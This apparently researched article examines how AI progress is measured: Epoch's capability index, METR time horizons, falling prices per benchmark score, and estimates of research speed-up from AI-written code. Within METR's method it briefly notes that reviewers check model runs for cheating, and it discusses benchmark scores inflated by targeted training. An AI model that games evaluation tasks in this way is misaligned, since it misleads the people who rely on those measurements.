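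Comparing one gap with another is more sensible. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", with OpenAI's o1-mini half a jump better than GPT-4. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of academic papers that test language models and found that the typical paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one then available. To make that figure understandable, they described it as 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Such comparisons work only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

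### Whether the distances are real

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis disagreed, arguing that the distances between scores come largely from the assumptions in the formula, and that the data support little more than a ranking of the models.

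The link function is one such assumption. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did. But the two curves imply different distances near the ends. Going from 88% to 98% is nearly twice as large a gain as going from 27% to 50% on the S-curve, but less than half as large on the straight line.

Lewis considered this a fairly minor problem, because any reasonable curve gives much the same overall picture. He found that even replacing each model's value with its rank hardly changes the chart, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But a chart can look sensible even when the distances on it are meaningless. Ranks are a terrible measure of progress because the top rank goes up by one with each new record, so a company that split one large improvement into 100 small releases would seem to make 100 times as much progress.

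He was more worried about how people choose benchmarks. Designers want tests that separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models might still get through the benchmarks at a steady pace.

The formula can in principle detect this, because it gives a narrow benchmark a steep slope. But it has to assume that every benchmark has the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness. On every benchmark, for example, a rise from 50% to 73% has to represent the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Researchers could instead choose benchmarks with equal slopes, which would give consistent distances in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but those distances still might not match distances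 in capability.

The choice of benchmarks matters most for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where these models are strongest. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the new benchmarks gave more weight in the index to what reasoning models do best, those models would score above the old trend even if AI in general was improving no faster.

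Lewis called the evidence for this far from conclusive. The slopes might instead be steeper because most of the tested models are recent and would score near the ceiling on older benchmarks. The formula may also have handled the steeper slopes correctly, in which case the acceleration is real.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures and finds the acceleration in three of them: the index, the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete, and a separate index of mathematics tests. For each of the three, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

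The fourth measure used only WeirdML and showed no acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to WeirdML giving models just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused their training on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. But the result can't settle whether Epoch AI or Lewis is right, because Lewis's explanation fits it too. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so the arrival of other tests can't have skewed the trend.

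Even if the acceleration is real, it may be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Both subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers.

Statistical tests for a change of pace can also give false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and found that it usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where the pace was constant. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

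Companies may also train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues calculated capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading companies report and once from benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress. Roughly one in five random splits of the benchmarks gave a difference at least that large, so this is weak evidence of a problem.

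### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

When Ho and colleagues extended their data back before 2023, they estimated a larger step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people were more impressed by the earlier one. GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the first step was about 0.6 units and the second about 1.0. Ho and colleagues described the second step as possibly twice as large as the first, but these values put it nearer 1.6 times.

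They suggested two explanations for the mismatch. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, so people saw the improvement in smaller steps. The estimate for GPT-3 is also unreliable, because few of its benchmark scores overlap with those of later models. Lewis argued more simply that distances on the index depend so much on the formula's assumptions that there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

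GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's, which makes it only about 5 times GPT-4's. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was the larger one on the index, but it came with a much smaller increase in compute, presumably because of better methods such as reasoning. This makes it even harder to use one past jump to predict another, as Aschenbrenner did.

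### What a single number hides

Two models with the same index value can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its index value on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored above their general value in software in most generations and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general value. Because these indexes compare Claude with other AI models, a higher value for software than for mathematics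 does not mean that Claude is better at programming than at mathematics by human standards.

The general value also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. New data can also change existing values, as when Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1. Changes that small hardly matter for a ranking, but adding a large group of programming tests could raise the values of the models that are best at programming.

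Other researchers have split the index into several numbers. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates older question-answering tests, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) and fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). It also places groups of people on these scales, which reveals differences that a single number could not express. By summer 2026, AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the paper attributes this more to broad recall than to skill at doing science. They were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and on fluid intelligence they had probably passed average people but not experts.

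The ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) project, by Zhou and colleagues, describes each model with 18 numbers. The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, such as attention, logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, and each level has a description. In spatial reasoning, for example, a level 3 task is to picture a thrown ball in a light wind and predict where it will land. In most fields of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 follow the stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study.

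A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more on the other dimensions. Unlike a value on the ECI, this number does not change when researchers test another model. The profiles also show patterns that a single number would hide. Larger models mainly know more, while models that reason step by step gain most in logic, in learning and abstraction, and in understanding other people's thoughts.

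One analysis plotted the profiles of 21 models against their release dates. The best models had improved on every dimension the analysts could track, mostly linearly, with no obvious change of pace in 2024. This is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because the sample was small and contained no Claude models, the questions were all text, and the analysts judged the absence of a change partly by eye. The analysts also estimated that the best models had passed level 5 on every dimension. No question in the set is rated above 5, so the highest scores come from models answering questions that are too easy for them.

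One of ADeLe's dimensions, volume, rates how long a question would take a competent person. Over most of the scale, each level represents ten times as long as the one below. Progress in levels was linear, so progress in hours was exponential.

### Evidence for a general capability

There is also good evidence that a single number captures something real. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, even on quite different subjects, so the formula can reproduce most of the variation in scores with only one number per model. The index also closely tracks the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete.

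Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the main patterns in a table of benchmark scores without specifying them in advance. Two patterns explained most of the differences between models. The first was roughly the general capability that the index measures. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

Psychologists find a similar pattern in people. Scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated, and IQ summarizes what they have in common. In AI, part of the correlation arises because newer models usually have more compute and better training, which help with nearly everything. Two unrelated skills would also correlate if both improved every year. The index is still as useful for ranking models, but this is a reason to doubt that one underlying ability is responsible for all the gains.

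The correlation also applies only to what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests in which people vote for the better of two answers. Ho and colleagues accept that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work.

Lewis had fewer doubts about the single dimension than about the distances along it. He thought the dimension exists because language models resemble one another, just as IQ works because human brains do. He expected scores to fit one dimension much less well if people took the AI benchmarks or AI models took IQ tests. An AI model can therefore be ahead of people at one task and behind them at another that people find easier. This unevenness looks strange only because we compare AI with ourselves. Lewis imagined a bat scientist who is just as puzzled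 that humans see so well but are so bad at sonar.

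## Evidence from the length of tasks AI can complete

Unlike a point on the capability index, an hour of work has an everyday meaning, so METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

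### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used until late 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
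3. It gives a model the same instructions, with software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the capability index:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

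Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Unlike the capability index, this scale has a unit that does not depend on AI, because it measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates for those.

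A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because 1,000 people could divide them up.

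GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly luck on each attempt.

### Doubling times and the measurement ceiling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates with more tasks. The last two columns of the table convert its doubling times into the units used for compute.

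| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | about 9 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | about 6 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17× | about 4 |

The faster rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days with the original 170 tasks and 131 days with the new set. The new set made the slope steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

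Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. A systematic error in the times, however, could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

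The larger problem is that METR is running out of tasks that models usually fail, and it needs many of these to locate the 50% point. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had successfully timed people on only five of them.

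In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR put the model's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 hours from Anthropic's own version of the capability index. His estimate is an extrapolation, because it exceeds the length of the longest task in METR's task set.

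METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assessed public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

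Nobody could check a 100,000-fold rise by timing people on the tasks. Starting from 12 hours, it would lead to tasks of 1.2 million hours, or about 600 years of full-time work for one person.

### Why twice the horizon is not twice the capability

Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one system's time horizon is twice as long as another's. But the horizon is not an amount of capability, so the first system is not necessarily twice as capable.

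Lewis showed this with two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.5 represents 293 units of progress, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. The progress made in the less than three months between the two versions would then exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis admitted that this comparison might be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its estimate was very uncertain. But on METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 to 289 for Opus 4.5, an increase that also exceeded all the progress before it. This happens with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together. Subtracting a starting value, such as GPT-2's horizon, hardly changes the comparison.

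The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks ordinary on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.5 is 6.4 doublings above GPT-4, which is at about 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 is another 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5. The second gap is about a fifth of the first, which is closer to how most users would describe the two gaps.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of task length can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models, estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also warn that difficulty could level off again, or rise unusually steeply,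 for tasks longer than the current ones.

### Where the exponential comes from

The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve has grown roughly linearly, and faster since about 2024. Lewis found that each extra 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The same test results therefore form a fairly steady line when we count tasks and an exponential curve when we convert them into hours.

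The 6% follows from the range of task lengths. From one second to 30 hours is a factor of 108,000, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling covers about 6% of them. A model's horizon could rise by a factor of about 100,000 just because the model went from solving almost none of these tasks to almost all of them.

Lewis proposed that the exponential trend reflects how people work more than how AI improves. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need rises exponentially, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of that time. For example, an adult can recall a times-table answer in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral mathematics exam. Few people would say that the exam question is a million times harder. If the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, steady growth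 in the difficulty AI can handle will make its time horizon grow exponentially.

Psychologists have found that the times people take on test questions roughly follow a bell curve once converted to logarithms, and that differences in ability seem to multiply or divide the time. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks from METR's own code. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it, and a "two-hour task" might take a different group one hour or four.

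Small gains in accuracy on single steps are another possible mechanism. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites research showing that these gains can add up to exponential growth in task length. Suppose a task fails if any step fails. A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has about a 50% chance of finishing 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer. This can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and the real gap is much larger.

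The opposing view is that time is the natural unit for measuring useful work. Employers pay for labor by the hour, and someone who delegates to AI has to assign and check work half as often if each task is twice as long. On this view, AI really is improving exponentially, and we perceive the progress as steady because we compress the scale, much as our hearing compresses a huge range of sound energy into a modest range of loudness.

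Lewis took this seriously but thought it led to strange conclusions about people. A five-year-old who grows up to earn a doctorate in mathematics would have become many orders of magnitude better at the subject. An AI model could then be 1,000 times better than the average expert and still be nowhere near superhuman. The economic argument is stronger if it is limited to the value of work, but that value depends on how much paid work is in the range a model has newly reached. Moving from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks, for example, is worth little to a firm whose tasks all take an hour.

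Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also work for tasks of several months. If so, a fairly small improvement in those skills could multiply the horizon enormously. One reader objected that junior programmers who can handle a project of several weeks cannot necessarily lead one that takes years, though neither side has data from such long tasks.

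### Agreement with the capability index

Ho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between their capability scores and METR's time horizons. Because the two measures come from mostly different tests, this is good evidence that both rank models by something real. The steep curve of the horizons also looks much like the straight line of the scores when the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

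The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Lewis suggested that the longer projects separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many small actions right in a row. Models improving at a constant pace would then appear to speed up as they went from completing mostly short tasks to completing long ones, which happened at about the time reasoning models arrived. If the newer benchmarks in the capability index had a similar effect, both measures would show an acceleration even if there wasn't one.

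### Reliability and kinds of work

A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses, so METR also reports the horizon at 80%. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). For Opus 4.6, Todd gives 14 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80%.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the long run, but they can grow by different amounts from one model to the next. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose about 2.5-fold and the 80% horizon only about 1.4-fold. A claim that a new model handles tasks "2.5 times as long" therefore needs to include the success rate. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

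The shape of the fitted curve can also produce odd results. According to Lewis, if Opus 4.6 were credited with solving all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon would fall by about a quarter, even though it would have more correct answers. The extra successes would make the curve steeper, so it would cross 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon would rise.

Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A separate estimate from early 2026 based on WeirdML gave a doubling time of about five months, similar to METR's, but its horizons were almost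 four times as long.

In some areas the measure hardly works, because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two for video understanding, and that a later study found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A model in such an area might fail many five-minute tasks and complete many five-hour ones, so a single horizon would not describe it well.

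METR's software tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks, and they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. A one-day horizon on these tasks therefore does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced programmer's work.

### The S-curve hypothesis

An exponential and the early part of an S-curve look almost the same, so a long run of doublings can't rule out a coming plateau. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the plateau might already be near. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point, after which the curve rises by less and less, came on June 6, 2025.

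The S-curve from Ge and colleagues fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they had chosen their curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR had minimized errors in the logarithm of task length. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models the most weight. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or 17 minutes, counts about ten times as much as a factor-of-two error on GPT-4. The S-curve also has one more parameter. Ge and colleagues accepted that the comparison was unfair and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous replacement.

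Later results contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve is at half its final height at its inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. GPT-5's horizon was longer on the newer set of tasks, and adjusting for that raises the ceiling to at most about seven hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though its wide confidence interval leaves some doubt that it exceeded the ceiling. There is very little doubt that Mythos Preview did, at 16 hours or more.

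Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, which is harder to test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to do so on June 6, 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so even Mythos Preview's result can't be used to choose between them.

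The evidence from after July is less direct, because horizons had become so hard to measure, but it also suggests that progress did not plateau. METR's November update still found exponential progress on tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, earlier that month, METR had estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers the whole period since October 2025 and relies partly on the capability index, so it does not directly measure progress after July.

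The idea behind the two-part model does not depend on its dates. Ge and colleagues proved that several S-curves multiplied together, each starting as the last one levels off, can look like one long exponential until the final curve flattens. In their account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning took over when those gains slowed. Extending the exponential therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, each before gains from the previous one level off.

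## Evidence from prices and workplace output

Money, lines of code and hours of work all have true zeros, so multiples of them are meaningful. But these are multiples of a price or an amount of output, and converting them into multiples of ability or useful results requires further assumptions.

### The price of a fixed score

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen. It used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between chatbots. For each benchmark, it took the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, and looked for later models that matched that score at a lower price than any before. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per million tokens.

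The price fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Much of this range comes from converting short periods into yearly rates:

| Score to match | First price | Last price | Total fall | Time taken | Fitted rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's, on general knowledge | $2.00 | $0.07 | 29× | 19 months | about 9× |
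| GPT-4o's, on doctoral-level science | $7.50 | $0.12 | 63× | 7 months | about 900× |

The second total is only about twice the first, but its yearly rate is 100 times higher. That rate is based on only four models, the minimum Epoch AI accepted. No price in the data fell 900-fold in a year. The largest fall, in the price of matching GPT-3's score on general knowledge, was about 860-fold and took nearly three years.

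Epoch AI warned that the fastest price drops were recent and might not last. A newer estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is slower, with the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks falling by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Smaller models, cheaper hardware and better algorithms contributed to these falls.

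Prices can still fall much faster than average in individual cases. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the same science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates that the price fell roughly 725-fold.

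### A price index for the whole market

These studies follow the cheapest model at each level, which may not be the one most customers buy. In *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026, revised in November), Zhu tried to measure prices across the whole market for text and code models. Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices, for 3,208 models from 86 providers, with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores.

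The simplest price index tracks the price of each model over time. By that method, prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead. To count this as a price fall, Zhu used a *hedonic* index, which adjusts prices for quality:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

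Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and δ measures how the price of a model of fixed capability changes from month to month.

The average logarithm of the listed price rose by 0.07 a year. But the average model on sale also became 1.46 standard deviations more capable over the 18 months, and at the market price of capability, that improvement alone would have raised the logarithm by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%).

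The estimated price decline depends heavily on the capability scale. Zhu suspected that some models had seen the questions in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the estimated decline by more than half under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. Lewis also doubted the distances between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

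The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. The August version of the study had reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year, but its data included a final month when the source of the prices changed. Zhu also withdrew an earlier result for the price per completed task, because the data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen.

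Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell faster, by about 70% a year, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models. This fall, too, came from new models rather than price cuts.

| Estimate | Times cheaper per year | What it follows | Years to become 100,000× cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
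| Zhu | 1.7× | Listed prices, adjusted for capability | 23 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3× | Prices on one marketplace, adjusted for capability | 9.6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5× to 10× | Price of fixed benchmark scores | 5 to 7.2 |
| Roodman | 13× | Cheapest way to reach fixed scores | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI (2025), median | 50× | Cheapest price per token at fixed scores | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI (2025), fastest | 900× | The same, for one score over seven months | 1.7 |

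Tracking the cheapest model explains only part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. The studies also cover different periods, and Roodman counted the total cost of reaching a score, which depends on the number of tokens a model uses as well as the price per token.

### Why 100 times cheaper is not 100 times more able

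This kind of study measures how the price of a fixed level of ability changes. GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 725 times less than o3 did, but both get about 75% of the questions right. A company that paid $300 for o3 to answer 1,000 such questions could now pay about 40 cents, and it would still get about 250 wrong answers. It could instead spend the $300 on about 750,000 questions, if it had that many worth asking.

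Lower prices can sometimes buy more ability, because a customer can afford to let the model try again. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a program that passes a set of tests. If the price falls 100-fold, the customer can buy 100 attempts for the same money, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. This works only if someone can easily recognize a correct answer and the model has some chance of producing one. The gain also depends on the initial success rate. Here the rate rises 63-fold, but the same price cut would only about double a success rate of 50%.

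Revenue is no better as a measure of ability. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on the marketplace halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96% in its first year. The model itself does not change in that time, but its share falls 25-fold because competitors release better models.

### From lines of code to research output

Companies also report large multiples for what their employees produce with AI. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged about 8 times as much code per day as they had before AI could write and run code by itself. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

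In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research the extra code represented. He used a *production function*, a formula from economics that relates the amount of output to the amounts of the inputs. His inputs were code and everything else that researchers do, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. The simplest version is called Cobb–Douglas:

*Y* = *q*(code)^β × *q*(other)^(1−β)

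*Y* is research output, the two *q*s are the amounts of each kind of work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, *Y* rises by a factor of *M*^β. Kwa set β at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, which gives:

8^0.5 = 2.83

He called this factor the *researcher uplift*. An uplift of 2.83 means AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.83 times faster at everything. The uplift depends heavily on the assumed share of coding. It is 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if the share is 70%.

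Research at an AI company also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is roughly (researcher speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.83 in researcher speed multiplies the pace of research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8.

By these formulas, an 8-fold increase in code produces a 1.8-fold increase in the pace of research. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which corresponds to about 12 times as much code.

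### Substitution between kinds of work

The Cobb–Douglas formula makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore also tried a more general formula, which has one more parameter, the *elasticity of substitution* σ:

*Y* = [β × *q*(code)^ρ + (1 − β) × *q*(other)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is close to zero, more of one kind of work is of little use without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When σ is large, one kind can easily replace the other, as with butter and margarine. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

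If coding were half of a researcher's job, and code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, then AI could at most double the researcher's output. Even if coding became instant, the other half of the job would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Researchers would then have no use for more than twice as much code, so the 8-fold increase is good evidence against this extreme case. Milder bottlenecks do appear, though. Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck as employees produced more code.

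Kwa found that for an 8-fold increase in code, the uplift hardly depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers gain little from extra code, so they would have moved most of their time to other work and could have produced 8 times as much code only if AI made them 23 times faster at it. If σ is 2, code is a good substitute for other work, so they would have spent 83% of their time on it and needed a speed-up of only 4.8 times. The uplift is almost the same in the two cases, 2.75 and 2.91, because the speed-up is larger when extra code is less useful.

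### Verbose and barely useful code

All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold.

AI also probably helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa adjusted for this, the uplift fell from 2.83 to between 2.3 and 2.7. When he also corrected for verbosity, it fell to between 1.8 and 2.1.

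He doubted that verbosity could explain much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and newer models did not seem much wordier than older ones.

People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. People at METR, for example, built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redid a project's entire statistical method for one check. Such code adds to the line count but not much to research. People may write some of it mainly because programming with AI is fun. Developers can also misjudge the benefit. In the METR trial, they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

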